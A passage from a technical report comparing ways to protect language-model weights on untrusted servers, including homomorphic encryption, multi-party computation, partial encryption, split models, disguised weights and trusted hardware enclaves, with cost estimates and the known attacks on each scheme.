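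The owner can save most of the space by encrypting the weights with a smaller modulus. With a 120-bit modulus, each weight takes 60 bytes and the model takes 480 gigabytes. This is still 30 times the original size, but it would fit in the combined memory of eight B200s.

A smaller modulus leaves less room for further computation. Each multiplication in Themis uses up about 59 bits of modulus, so a ciphertext with 120 bits has room for one. The server can easily shrink the modulus of the user's encrypted numbers to match the weights. After the server multiplies them and rescales, the result has no levels left, and the server must bootstrap it before doing anything else with it.

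In Llama 3 8B, the seven weight matrices in each layer produce a total of 43,008 numbers per token. For a 128-token prompt, the server would have to refresh 168 ciphertexts per layer by bootstrapping to cover all these outputs. The values passed between layers fill only 16. Themis already spends a fifth of its time on bootstrapping, so the extra refreshes could add a lot of time.

The owner can also choose a number of levels in between. Each extra level adds about 30 bytes per weight, or 236 gigabytes for the whole model, and lets the server do one more multiplication before refreshing the result.

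A standard trick halves the storage again, from 6.8 terabytes to 3.4 and from 480 gigabytes to 240. As in the toy scheme, the second part of a ciphertext is random, so the owner can send a short seed from which the server generates that polynomial when needed. The server still has to expand the ciphertexts to compute with them.

### How much time encrypted weights would add

No one seems to have published timings for a large language model with encrypted weights. A rough estimate can start from Themis. If every layer takes as long as the first, Themis spends about 170 of its 366 seconds multiplying by weights. The estimate then depends on how much longer those multiplications take when both factors are ciphertexts.

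Gentry and Lee's tests gave a ratio of about three between encrypted and readable weights. The general method of Bae and colleagues uses eight ordinary matrix products where readable weights need one, which suggests a ratio of up to eight.

Themis itself allows a cruder comparison, since attention already multiplies encrypted numbers by each other:

```
weights      218 million × 128 tokens   ≈ 27.9 billion multiplications in 5.32 s
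attention    2 × 128 × 128 × 4,096      ≈ 134 million multiplications in 0.80 s
```

Each multiplication in attention took about 31 times as long. This ratio overstates the difference between the two operations, because the matrices in attention are much smaller and the server has fewer multiplications over which to spread its rotations and key switches. It does show that a matrix poorly suited to the scheme can make each multiplication much slower.

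| Basis of the estimate | Ratio | Time for a 128-token prompt on one H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Themis as measured, weights readable | 1 | 6 minutes |
| Gentry and Lee's tests | 3 | 12 minutes |
| Bae and colleagues' general method | 8 | 26 minutes |
| Attention in Themis | 31 | 91 minutes |

Inference would actually take longer than these times, which exclude the additional bootstrapping and assume that the server has already loaded all the encrypted weights. A single H100 would have to fetch the weights from elsewhere in pieces.

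Encrypting the weights would also prevent the server from saving time by processing the public part of a prompt without encryption. Fan and colleagues describe a system by Park and colleagues that uses this shortcut to process a 4,096-token prompt for Llama 2 7B in 85 seconds on eight consumer graphics cards. Only the last 128 tokens are secret, and the rest are public text such as standard instructions. If the weights were encrypted, every number computed from a public token would be encrypted too, and the server would have to do the slow encrypted computation for all 4,096 tokens.

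Losing the shortcut could matter less to an owner who constantly reuses the same instructions, because the server could compute the encrypted keys and values for those instructions once and store them. Storing them would take up memory, as usual.

### From handwritten digits to language models

CryptoNets, published in 2016 by researchers mostly at Microsoft, used a small network to recognise handwritten digits. On a single PC, it could process about 59,000 images an hour in batches of 4,096, but each batch took about four minutes, even if it held only one image.

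By 2025, researchers had moved on to language models. *EncryptedLLM* timed GPT-2, a small early text generator, under encryption on a graphics processor. THOR took 602 seconds to run BERT on a 128-token input using an A100, according to Fan and colleagues, and a later system, MOAI, took 141 seconds on a newer H200. DESILO says further optimisation has since cut THOR's time to about two minutes, with accuracy within about one percentage point of the unencrypted model's.

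Faisal names Sylph as the best academic prototype for generating text. It produces one token every 12 seconds, and Bel-0 is about 20 times faster.

Newer chips explain some of this progress, though probably not most of it. On the same H100, with the same model and encryption settings, Themis was 4.5 times as fast as the adapted THOR, mainly because it arranges the numbers better. Such a large gain from reorganising the work suggests further speedups will follow.

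But all these improvements were for encrypted data and readable weights. Some, such as faster bootstrapping and better polynomials, would also help with encrypted weights. However, the biggest single saving in Themis's weight multiplications came from preparing readable weights more efficiently, which doesn't help a server that receives them encrypted.

### Accelerators and new schemes

Companies have promised larger gains from specialized hardware. Tech.eu's *KU Leuven spinoff Belfort unveils encrypted-compute accelerator and raises $6M* (2025) reported that Belfort had launched hardware to process encrypted data in real time. Fourteen months later, the company presented Bel-0 on ordinary Nvidia chips, and it still describes dedicated hardware for encrypted AI as a future product. Bel-0's speed is therefore weak evidence of how well such hardware could run a language model.

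In May, DESILO (2026) made a similarly large claim for the Gentry-Lee scheme, announcing performance improvements of "hundreds of times" in core computations. The company had added the scheme to its commercial software in April. The claim concerns matrix operations, and Shokri and Tsoutsos found no comparable gain when they tested bootstrapping.

A large speedup in one operation also produces a smaller speedup in the whole model if the other operations stay the same. In Fan and colleagues' breakdown of one layer, the feed-forward part, attention and the other weight matrices took 7.05 of 11.12 seconds. If a new scheme reduced that time to zero, the layer would still take 4.07 seconds, and the model would run only 2.7 times as fast.

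The scheme looks more favourable when the weights are hidden. In the most pessimistic estimate above, multiplying by weights takes 96% of the running time, so a faster way to multiply two encrypted matrices would speed up almost the whole computation. This is the strongest reason to expect new schemes to help model owners more than they help users who only want to hide their prompts, but a complete model still needs to be timed this way.

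### Belfort's target for 2029

Belfort plans to release its own model, Bel-1, in 2027. Faisal reports that it will have 27 billion weights in fewer, wider layers, which suits encrypted computation because the server can bootstrap less often. Dedicated hardware is to follow, and De Poorter says the aim is to make encrypted AI cheaper than running models in-house by 2029.

That is an easier target than matching ordinary cloud services, because a company that buys its own machines pays for them around the clock, even if its staff use them for only a few hours a day. Belfort would have to halve its costs every four months for three years to close a 600-fold gap by the end of 2029.

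Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, is more reserved. Takvim reports that he considers Bel-0 a major technical achievement for private AI but thinks it is far too early for practical use. Unlike most people who make forecasts about homomorphic encryption, he has no product to sell here. In the early days of ChatGPT, Zama's chief technology officer thought the tools for encrypted chatbots were just a step away, according to TechRadar's *This company believes to have the solution to ChatGPT privacy problems*. Bel-0 appeared four years after ChatGPT's launch, and its makers advise using it only with test data.

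Meeting the 2029 target would help model owners even if nobody encrypted weights. If inference on encrypted prompts became affordable, an owner could keep the model on its own machines and still serve the banks and ministries that now insist on having it on their premises.

### What larger models would multiply

A model with eight billion weights is small by current standards. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in the same family as Bel-0's, has about 50 times as many. Its weights would take up 344 terabytes when encrypted with the 1,700-bit modulus and 24 terabytes with the 120-bit modulus. A trillion weights would take up 850 and 60 terabytes, respectively.

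The time spent multiplying by weights grows in the same proportion. At Themis's speed, one H100 would need about 2.4 hours for this part of a 128-token prompt with readable weights, and over seven hours with encrypted weights, using Gentry and Lee's ratio of three. More chips would shorten the wait but not reduce the total work, and the speedup is rarely proportional to the number of chips. When Zhu and colleagues went from one A100 to four, the time for a 2,048-token input fell from 77.3 minutes to 36.

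Bootstrapping time grows more slowly than the time spent multiplying by weights, because it depends on how many numbers pass through the layers. The 405-billion-weight model has 126 layers instead of 32, and each token's list is four times as long, so the server has about 16 times as many numbers to refresh. As models get larger, the server therefore spends a growing share of its time multiplying by weights, which is the step that encrypting the weights slows down.

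Encryption adds an especially large amount of computation for models that use only some of their weights for each token. The selection of weights depends on numbers the model has just computed, which the server can't read, so the server has to run every part of the model and cancel out the results it doesn't need. A model that normally uses 50 billion of its trillion weights per token would have to use all of them, 20 times as many. The key holder could instead decrypt each selection for the server, but would have to do this at every such layer, and the selections would reveal something about the prompt and the model.

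Longer texts require more computation and memory. Standard attention compares every token with every other, so doubling the input roughly quadruples that work. Zhu and colleagues chose a model without standard attention for this reason. The server must also store the keys and values of all previous tokens. In Llama 3 8B these are 65,536 numbers per token, which take up 131 kilobytes without encryption. At 850 bytes per encrypted number, they take up 56 megabytes per token, so a document of 100,000 tokens would need 5.6 terabytes in addition to the weights.

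## Can the weights be split among servers or only partly hidden?

Running a whole model on ciphertexts is slow, so researchers have looked for ways to hide weights with less encryption or none. An owner can split each weight between two servers, encrypt only some of the weights, keep a small but essential part of the model on a trusted machine, or disguise the weights with a secret transformation. These methods should all run faster than full encryption, but each relies on an extra assumption about the attacker.

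### One weight on two servers

In secure multi-party computation (MPC), several servers compute jointly on data that the owner has divided among them. Suppose a weight is 7. The owner writes it as 12 − 5, gives 12 to one server and −5 to the other, and both multiply their number by an input of 3:

```
server 1    12 × 3 =  36
server 2    -5 × 3 = -15
sum                   21   = 7 × 3
```

The servers don't need to contact each other for this. Real systems draw one share at random from a huge range and let the numbers wrap around, so an attacker who sees only one share learns nothing about the weight, however much computing power they have.

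From the second layer on, the servers must keep the input split as well, since anyone who saw the intermediate results could work back to the weights. Suppose the servers hold the 3 as −6 and 9. The product then includes 12 × 9, and neither server has both factors. The usual solution, which Donald Beaver published in 1991, uses random numbers a and b and their product c. Somebody prepares these in advance and splits them in the same way:

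```
              weight   input     a     b     c
server 1        12      -6      10     5     1
server 2        -5       9      -6    -3     7
total            7       3       4     2     8

both reveal     weight - a = 3        input - b = 1

server 1    1 + 3×5    + 1×10   + 3×1  =  29
server 2    7 + 3×(-3) + 1×(-6)        =  -8
sum                                       21
```

The servers learn only the 3 and the 1, and they can't infer anything about the weight or the input from these numbers as long as a and b stay secret. The servers need new random numbers for every new input.

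If both servers could read the weight, each would multiply its share of the input by 7, and they wouldn't have to exchange anything. Hiding the weights therefore adds communication to every matrix multiplication. But the servers have to communicate anyway for functions such as softmax, which take up most of the running time (over 77%, according to a figure cited in *SecureRouter* by Zhang, Zheng and Lou, 2026). Hiding the weights therefore probably adds less overhead to MPC than to homomorphic encryption.

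### What two servers cost

Zhang and colleagues split both the user's input and the weights. They tested BERT models on two machines, each with an Nvidia 3090 graphics card, over a fast local connection of 10 gigabits per second:

| Model | Weights | Time per input | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 4.4 million | 4.11 s | 1.86 GB |
| BERT-base | 110 million | 69.71 s | 58.50 GB |
| BERT-large | 340 million | 199.78 s | 156.31 GB |

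Exchanging the data for BERT-large takes about 125 seconds at 10 gigabits per second, more than half of the total time, and would take about 21 minutes at one gigabit per second. Cloud companies usually also charge for data that leaves their network. At an assumed five cents per gigabyte, classifying one short text with BERT-large would cost nearly eight dollars in transfer fees.

These times still compare fairly well with THOR's two minutes for BERT under homomorphic encryption, where the server can read the weights. The comparison is rough because the hardware and perhaps the input length differ.

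Zhang and colleagues save time by keeping several models of different sizes and sending easy inputs to the smaller ones. The servers make this choice without learning which model they have picked. This nearly halves the average time compared with SecFormer, an earlier system that takes 37.75 seconds to run its own modified version of BERT-large. An owner who wants to protect one very large model gains little, because that model runs no faster.

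Memory is less of a problem. BERT-large takes up 3.1 gigabytes on the servers, or about nine bytes per weight. At eight bytes per share, a trillion weights would need eight terabytes on each server, compared with 60 terabytes for homomorphic ciphertexts with the small 120-bit modulus.

### Two servers that must not cooperate

If the weights are split between two servers, an attacker who takes over one gets only random numbers, but can recover the model by taking over both. *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (2026) therefore describes the fundamental security assumption of MPC as separate, independent operators that don't collude. Two machines rented from the same cloud company don't satisfy this assumption.

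The owner can make an old stolen share useless by regularly changing both shares while keeping their sum the same. If the servers hold 12 and −5 for a weight of 7, the owner can add 8 to the first share and subtract 8 from the second. The servers then hold 20 and −13, which still add up to 7. Somebody who copied the 12 before the change and steals the −13 afterwards gets −1 instead of the weight. To recover the weight, an attacker has to break into both servers between two such changes.

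Zhang and colleagues also assume that both servers follow the protocol. A malicious server could add 1 to its share of the input, which changes the result from 7 × 3 = 21 to 7 × 4 = 28. If this happens in the last layer, a user working with that server can subtract the original answer from the altered one to get the weight, 28 − 21 = 7. Some protocols detect such changes, but their checks take extra time.

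Much of the recent progress in MPC doesn't help model owners. For example, the protocol in *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) is for models whose weights are public, and it hides only the user's questions. It lets a user run a model on two servers even if both cheat, provided that they don't collude. It is about 11 to 14 times as fast as SIGMA, the best earlier system, and the servers do no more work than for ordinary inference. To use Llama 2 70B, the user stores 179 megabytes instead of the model's 140 gigabytes.

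*FuseFSS* (2026), another two-server system, is meant to protect prompts and the numbers computed from them. *EncFormer* (2026) combines MPC with homomorphic encryption to protect users' inputs and is 1.3 to 9.8 times as fast as earlier systems that combine the two.

*SecureRouter* is ambiguous about who holds the shares. In one passage, the user and the model provider hold them, and in another, two servers that don't collude hold them. Only the second arrangement hides the weights from companies whose machines the owner rents.

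### Encrypting only the most important weights

A second server is unnecessary if the owner accepts that part of the model is readable. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *PrivDNN*, consider an image classifier that runs on the customer's own machines. The owner encrypts a small number of "core neurons" with CKKS and sends the rest in plaintext. (A neuron here is a filter, a small block of weights that looks for one pattern in the image.)

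To choose the core neurons, the owner tries each candidate in turn and measures the model's accuracy for an authorised customer and for a thief who has to leave out the encrypted neurons. The owner encrypts the neuron that best keeps the customer's accuracy high and the thief's low, then repeats the search until the budget is used up. In networks small enough to try every possible selection, Ren and colleagues found that this method chose the best one in 13 of 18 cases.

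The customer runs the plaintext neurons normally and the core neurons under encryption. It then multiplies the encrypted results by a random number to disguise them and sends them to the owner, who decrypts and returns them. The customer removes the random number and computes the remaining layers in plaintext. The owner has to be online for every batch of images.

This took 190 seconds for 5,000 images of handwritten digits, almost 30 times as fast as the 5,647 seconds for a fully encrypted network. About 19% of the multiplications were still encrypted, which alone would account for only a fivefold speedup. Most of the remaining speedup probably comes from smaller ciphertexts, since the customer needs only enough levels for two layers instead of the whole network.

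Rizomiliotis and colleagues use a simpler rule and encrypt either a random selection of weights or those with the largest values. Weights that share a ciphertext must be encrypted or revealed together. In one layer, encrypting all the weights made the multiplications 36 times slower than leaving them readable, while encrypting a fifth made them eight times slower. The speedup from partial encryption is smaller when the timing includes rescaling, which every multiplication needs. In another layer, including rescaling reduced the speedup from fourfold to twofold.

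### Rebuilding the missing part

Rizomiliotis and colleagues measure security by how much more accurate a thief's copy is when some of the weights are readable than when all are hidden. Their original network was right about 80% of the time on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten categories. The thief's copy reached at most about 58% when 10% of the weights were encrypted, and was no better than random guessing when 30% were. They conclude that an owner could reveal up to 80% of such a network's weights with practically no loss of security.

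In a simpler network for handwritten digits, however, the thief could still recognise roughly 77% to 94% of the digits with 30% of the weights encrypted, depending on how the owner chose those weights.

The thief in the experiments is also very weak. The definition covers every efficient attack, but this thief only replaces the missing weights with zeros, averages or random numbers, and has no data to train them.

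Ren and colleagues gave their thief 1,000 labelled images. The thief resets the encrypted weights and then trains the whole network, starting from the readable ones. The columns in the middle show the accuracy of the thief's copy when the owner encrypts 50%, 75% or all of the neurons in the first two layers:

| Images | Original | 50% | 75% | 100% | Trained from scratch on the same 1,000 images |
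|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.2% | 83.6% | 58.2% | 30.2% | 49.9% |
| Traffic signs | 93.5% | 92.7% | 90.4% | 5.4% | 91.5% |
| Tiny-ImageNet (right answer among the top five) | 72.0% | 66.2% | 61.9% | 4.2% | 10.1% |

The readable weights helped the thief a great deal. On Tiny-ImageNet, the thief reached 10% accuracy with 1,000 images alone and 62% with the same images plus a model missing three-quarters of its first two layers. Ren and colleagues still consider the networks relatively resilient because the copies are usually noticeably less accurate than the originals.

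Encrypting the first two layers completely seems to stop the attack, which then reaches only 5.4% for the traffic signs. But a thief could reach 91.5% by ignoring the stolen weights and training from scratch, so the low figures suggest that the attack's training method didn't suit this case. Ren and colleagues expect more effective attacks.

Neither group tested a language model. A thief with a partly encrypted language model could easily find training data, because the internet is full of text and the model's own answers can serve as examples. In the larger image networks, the first two layers contain less than 5% of the weights, so encrypting only those layers leaves over 95% of the model in plaintext on the customer's machine. The customer can keep those weights indefinitely and try better attacks as they appear.

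The encrypted part is also vulnerable because a customer can send the encrypted weights themselves to the owner for decryption, much as in the Silver Platter attack. Ren and colleagues respond by having the owner pass everything it decrypts through an additional secret layer. But even an honest customer knows the numbers that go into the encrypted neurons and the decrypted numbers that come out. The customer could probably train replacement neurons on these pairs, which the recovery experiment didn't test.

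### A small part on a trusted machine

*SLIP-SEC* (Jain, Lokam and colleagues, 2025) describes why such pairs are dangerous. If an attacker knows the input and output of a layer, each number in the output gives an equation in which only the weights are unknown. With enough such pairs, the attacker can solve for all the weights. In the toy layer at the start of this report, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) would each reveal one column of weights.

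Their protocol, SLIP, divides the model between a trusted machine and an untrusted one, which does most of the work. The owner writes each weight matrix as a sum of two matrices and sends one of them to the server. To decide what to keep, it can use singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix down into simple components and orders them by size. For example:

```
    W             owner keeps      server gets
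|  3   1 |   =   |  2   2 |   +   |  1  -1 |
|  1   3 |       |  2   2 |       | -1   1 |
```

The owner keeps the largest component. It is the column (1, 1) times the row (2, 2), so applying it takes few multiplications. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, applying the 40 largest components takes about 2% as many multiplications as applying the whole matrix.

For an input of (4, 1), the two machines compute the layer like this:

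```
owner picks a random mask                 (10, 3)
owner sends the input plus the mask       (14, 4)
server multiplies by its matrix           (10, -10)
owner subtracts server's matrix × mask    (10, -10) - (7, -7) = (3, -3)
owner adds own matrix × input             (3, -3) + (10, 10)  = (13, 7)
```

The result, (13, 7), is what W would have produced. The owner applies the non-linear function, picks a new mask and continues with the next layer. The server sees only masked intermediate values, so it can't set up the equations. It does see the user's input and the final answer, so SLIP protects the weights but not the user's data.

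### What SLIP proves

Jain and colleagues define two properties. A division of the model is **safe** if a thief who has the server's part and can query the model can't build a much more accurate copy than a thief who can only query it. The protocol is **secure** if the server learns nothing beyond the input, the answer and its own part of the model. They prove security by showing that a program given only these three things could generate messages that look exactly like the owner's. Because the masks are completely random, the proof doesn't rely on an unproven assumption that some problem is hard to solve.

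They also add a check against a server that returns wrong results. In the example, the owner could pick the secret test numbers (2, 1) and multiply them by the server's matrix in advance, which gives (1, −1). The owner then compares 2×10 + 1×(−10) with 1×14 − 1×4. Both equal 10, so the result passes. With arithmetic modulo a prime p, a wrong result passes one such test with probability 1/p. With k tests in each of L layers, the chance of accepting a wrong answer is at most L/p^k. For 32 layers, one test per layer and a 31-bit prime, this bound is about one in 67 million.

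The scheme protects the weights only if the division is safe, which Jain and colleagues assume in their proofs. They describe singular value decomposition as a heuristic. An attacker who takes over the server gets everything except the largest components of each matrix. Those components make up a small share of the numbers, and a common way of fine-tuning language models with little compute trains additions of the same form. The attackers in *PrivDNN* did well by training on only a little data, so an owner should want strong evidence that the same approach fails here.

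### The cost of asking the owner at every step

Jain and colleagues give no timings in *SLIP-SEC*. They say that their earlier paper on SLIP showed that it preserves a model's accuracy and speed. The communication can be estimated for Llama 3 8B, assuming that the owner divides all seven matrices in each layer and that each masked number takes up four bytes:

```
numbers sent to the server      26,624 per layer
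numbers sent back               43,008 per layer
data per token                  69,632 × 32 layers × 4 bytes   ≈ 8.9 MB
exchanges per token             4 × 32 layers                  = 128
```

Within one data centre, where an exchange might take a tenth of a millisecond, the exchanges add only about 13 milliseconds per token. If the trusted machine is in another city and each exchange takes 10 milliseconds, the server spends 1.3 seconds per token waiting. Splitting fewer matrices reduces the delay but leaves more of the model readable.

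The trusted machine also has to do more than multiply by its small matrices. It needs the product of each mask and the server's matrix, which was (7, −7) in the example. Computing this takes as many multiplications as the server does for the real input. The owner can do it in advance, but a mask is secure only if it is used once, so the work must be repeated for every token. Jain and colleagues call a protocol efficient if the trusted machine does at most about a tenth of the work of running the model alone, which seems to leave out this preparation. SLIP would then let the owner answer faster at busy times without reducing its total computation much.

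The trusted part can also sit inside the server. In *Computation on Encrypted Data using Data Flow Authentication*, Fischer, Fuhry and colleagues (2017) ran a small medical neural network with encrypted weights in 0.86 seconds. A hardware-protected module handled the steps that their encryption couldn't. They attached secret labels to the encrypted values so that the module would process only results of the intended computation. Such labels address the weakness behind the Silver Platter attack.

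*Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) divides the work the other way round. The cloud provider does every computation that involves weights, and the user's side does the rest. This protects the weights from users, but the owner has to trust the provider's hardware.

### Weights locked with a key

Some researchers have tried to build the protection into the weights, so that a stolen model is useless without a key. In DeepLock, which Alam and colleagues proposed in 2020, the owner encrypts each weight with a separate key derived from one master key. The small image networks they tested gave random answers when the master key was wrong.

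DeepLock still has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so on an untrusted server it protects them about as well as an ordinary encrypted file. Other schemes from those years changed a few dozen important weights or reversed the signs of some calculations. They avoided much of the decryption, but thieves could repair many of these models by training them on a little data.

### Shuffled numbers

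A newer idea is to disguise the model and its inputs so that the server can compute with them without removing the disguise. Buban, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call their version Equivariant Encryption in *Encrypted Large Model Inference*. They work at Nesa, which runs models on networks of independent machines. They claim that their method adds "near-zero" delay and gives exactly the same answers as the original model.

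The simplest disguise of this kind changes the order of the numbers. In the toy layer, the user swaps the two inputs, and the owner swaps the rows and columns of the matrix to match:

```
original     |  2    -1 |  × | 4 |  =  | 7 |
             | 0.5    3 |    | 1 |     | 5 |

disguised    |  3   0.5 |  × | 1 |  =  | 5 |
             | -1     2 |    | 4 |     | 7 |
```

The server does the same four multiplications as before and gets the right numbers in the wrong order, and the user swaps them back. Replacing negative numbers with zero works just as well on shuffled numbers, so the shuffling can continue through all the layers. This is why the method adds almost no overhead.

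Buban and colleagues define their method by two requirements. Decrypting an encrypted message must return the original message, and computing on the encrypted message must give the right result after decryption. Neither requirement concerns secrecy, so a method that leaves every message unchanged would meet both.

The standard definition of secure encryption is a game, which Fischer and colleagues adapt for their scheme. An attacker chooses two messages and receives the encryption of one, picked at random. The attacker may also have other messages encrypted. The encryption is secure if no efficient attacker can identify the encrypted message noticeably more than half the time. A fixed shuffle fails if the attacker may have the same two messages encrypted again, because each message always encrypts to the same result and the attacker can compare. Homomorphic encryption adds fresh noise to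 every ciphertext to prevent this.

Buban and colleagues base security instead on a "large combinatorial space", meaning that there are too many possible disguises to try. But a newspaper puzzle that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible solutions, and people solve such puzzles by hand, looking for common letters. In the attack Buban and colleagues analyse, the disguise replaces each token with another from a vocabulary of up to 128,000. The attacker collects disguised questions and answers and looks for a replacement table that makes them fit the model's normal behaviour. Some tokens are far more common than others, which gives the attacker a place to start.

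The method is mainly meant to protect users' data, and it protects weights even less. The server holds the disguised weights and can copy them. In the example, the numbers 3, 0.5, −1 and 2 are all still there. Once a thief works out the token replacement table, the copy works as well as the original. The thief can take as long as necessary, because the copy can generate unlimited disguised text to study. If the owner built the model by fine-tuning a public one, the thief may also be able to match the shuffled rows to the public rows they came from.

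A more complicated transformation might be harder to undo, but the options are limited because the model's answers must stay exact. Llama's activation function treats each number separately, so a transformation that mixes several numbers together would change the result. An exact transformation can therefore do little more than reorder the numbers around this function.

Cryptographers know a provably secure way to disguise a program, called obfuscation, but it takes enormous amounts of time and storage. Jain and colleagues cite an estimate for a program that only checks whether 32 bits are all 1. Disguising it takes 23.5 minutes, the result fills 11.6 gigabytes, and running it once takes 77 seconds.

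## Why do deployed systems use trusted hardware instead?

An owner can also let the server decrypt the weights, but only inside an enclave, or trusted execution environment (TEE), which the server's operator can't look into. Liu and Zhang's system kept the key in an enclave, and in this approach the enclave holds the weights as well. The weights are unencrypted there, so the server can multiply them at close to normal speed. But the owner has to trust the chip's maker instead of relying on a mathematical guarantee.

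Amazon, Google and Microsoft already rent out machines with trusted hardware, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic. Cohere, which develops language models, offers a service called Model Vault Encrypted. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains that the service runs inference in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the CPU encrypts and shields from the cloud operator. Because prompts and weights also pass through the GPU, the service has to protect them there too.

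### From an encrypted file to a running model

The owner encrypts the weights with a data key and uploads them, as before. The remaining problem is to get the data key to the enclave and to nothing else on the machine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe the usual sequence:

1. The operator starts an enclave containing a loader program. The hardware computes a measurement, which is a hash of the software it has started.
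2. The enclave creates a fresh pair of keys and keeps the private one. The hardware signs a statement containing the measurement and the public key. This statement is the attestation.
3. A key service checks the signature and compares the measurement with a list of approved ones.
4. If they match, the service encrypts the data key with the enclave's public key and sends it over.
5. The enclave recovers the data key, decrypts the weights and passes them to the GPU.

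In simplified form, with P as the enclave's public key:

```
measurement    M1 = Hash(0,  firmware)
               M2 = Hash(M1, operating system)
               M3 = Hash(M2, loader program)
attestation    Sign(chip's secret key, [M3, challenge, P])
key release    Encrypt(P, data key)
```

If the operator changes one byte of the operating system, M2 and M3 change, and the key service refuses to release the key. Many key services first send a random number, called the challenge, so that nobody can reuse an old attestation. Including P stops the operator from getting the key by forwarding a genuine enclave's attestation, since only that enclave can decrypt the service's reply.

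The loader can't contain any secrets, because the operator can read its code before starting it. The owner also needs to read the code, to check that the loader won't send the weights anywhere. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a build process that produces exactly the same program every time. Each party can then compile the source code independently and compare the result with the program the operator runs.

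An enclave's measurement covers only what is present at startup. Tinfoil, a company that hosts software in enclaves, points out that inference servers usually load the weights from disk later, so it checks the weights' integrity separately. Otherwise, an operator might swap the model without changing the measurement.

### What the key service does, and what the hardware adds

The key service makes a data key available to one particular server, as the proxies do in split-key re-encryption. Unlike the proxies, an ordinary key service can read the data key. If the cloud company that runs the enclave also runs the key service, it could use the service to decrypt the weights. The owner can instead run the service on its own machines or place it in an enclave too.

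Splitting the data key would help here as well. The owner could give shares to several services, each of which would check the attestation before sending its share to the enclave. Proxy re-encryption is less suitable because the enclave creates a new key pair at every start. The owner would have to use their secret key, which was supposed to stay offline, to produce a new re-encryption key each time.

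When a server receives a data key through re-encryption proxies, its operator can copy the key. With trusted hardware, the key goes to a program whose memory the operator can't read. This makes ending a server's access more effective, because the owner can approve only a loader that erases the key when its permission runs out, and the operator has had no chance to copy the key beforehand.

An old loader with a known security flaw remains a danger if the owner forgets to remove its measurement from the approved list. An attacker can deliberately start that version, let it obtain the key and then break into it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this attack "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave".

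### Onto the GPU

The CPU's isolation doesn't automatically extend to the GPU, which is a separate device. Some GPUs, such as Nvidia's H100, have their own isolated mode and attestation. The CPU's enclave re-encrypts the weights before sending them to the GPU, which decrypts them. In another design, only the GPU can obtain the key, so the CPU passes along the encrypted weights without being able to read them.

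If the GPU has no such mode, the operator can attach it to the CPU's enclave and block other programs from using it. The weights then travel unencrypted between the two chips, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this arrangement is "not airtight".

In every design, the GPU computes on plaintext weights, so the overhead comes mainly from moving data into and out of the protected areas. In a 2025 comparison of hardware for confidential inference, Chrapek and colleagues found that an H100 lost 4 to 8% of its throughput, and that the loss shrank as batches and inputs grew. With an 8% loss, a model that normally generates 140 tokens a second would generate about 129. Bel-0 generates about two tokens a second, and the server can read its weights.

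Loading a model takes longer in this mode. The CPU had to encrypt everything it sent to the H100, which limited transfers to about four gigabytes a second in Nvidia's original measurements. At that rate, Llama 3 8B loads in four seconds and a two-terabyte model in a little over eight minutes. The server loads the model only when it starts.

Large models need several GPUs, which have to exchange intermediate results constantly. Take Llama 3.1 70B, with 80 layers and lists of 8,192 numbers, on chips that exchange results twice per layer:

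```
per token         80 × 2 × 8,192 × 2 bytes    ≈ 2.6 MB
at 4 GB/s         2.6 MB / 4 GB/s             ≈ 0.7 ms
for 64 users      64 × 0.66 ms                ≈ 42 ms
```

An extra 42 milliseconds per token could easily double the waiting time, so the chips need their fast direct links. The H100 doesn't encrypt these links, but Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, does. Nvidia says throughput stays nearly the same as without protection, but independent measurements of multi-GPU serving seem scarce. Pattern Labs and Anthropic left the security of links between GPUs out of their analysis.

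### The advice from Anthropic and RAND

In June 2025, Pattern Labs and Anthropic ruled out homomorphic encryption as too immature. They therefore needed somewhere to decrypt the weights, and chose a hardware enclave because it exposes the weights to the fewest people.

The research organisation RAND had reached a similar recommendation a year earlier by considering the attackers. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues define five security levels. The top two, SL4 and SL5, are for models with dangerous capabilities, and should withstand thieves ranging from leading cyber-capable institutions to the most capable states. As Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise it, RAND strongly recommends confidential computing at both levels, when it is available, under three conditions:

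- The enclave has protection against physical attacks.
- A key that the enclave itself generates and stores encrypts the weights.
- The code in the enclave is fixed in advance, audited and signed.

The second condition rules out the convenient key service in a cloud account. It is also hard to meet, because some enclaves have no permanent storage, and a key held only in memory is lost when the machine restarts. At SL5, RAND also wants the owner to employ experts who look for unknown flaws in the components that protect the weights.

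Pattern Labs and Anthropic do not appear to have revised their view that homomorphic encryption is impractical. It has become much faster since 2025, but the fast systems leave the model's weights unencrypted, and they run models with eight billion weights, far smaller than those Pattern Labs and Anthropic had in mind. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) also called homomorphic encryption impractical, because a model with about 100 million weights needed several minutes per pass. Bel-0 has since improved on that performance for encrypted prompts, but not for encrypted weights.

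### An encrypted file format

Zhu, Li and colleagues designed CryptoTensors to make encrypted weights as easy to distribute as ordinary ones. Many developers publish models as Safetensors files, which have a readable header listing the model's tensors (its matrices and other blocks of weights), followed by the numbers themselves. CryptoTensors keeps this layout but encrypts each tensor's numbers with a separate random AES key, then encrypts those keys with a master key. The header stores the encrypted keys, the rules for releasing the master key, and a signature that reveals any tampering.

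Encrypted tensors take up exactly as much space as plain ones, so existing software finds them in the same positions. For a model with eight billion weights and 399 tensors, the header grows by only 99 kilobytes.

Zhu and colleagues tested the format with models from the Qwen3 family and two common inference programs, Transformers and vLLM:

| Model and program | Loading, plain | Loading, encrypted | Tokens per second, plain | Tokens per second, encrypted |
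|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Transformers | 4.6 s | 25.6 s | 22.0 | 22.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, vLLM | 1.7 s | 27.1 s | 115.9 | 112.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, Transformers | 21.2 s | 107.7 s | 10.3 | 10.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, vLLM | 7.6 s | 111.9 s | 43.1 | 42.9 |

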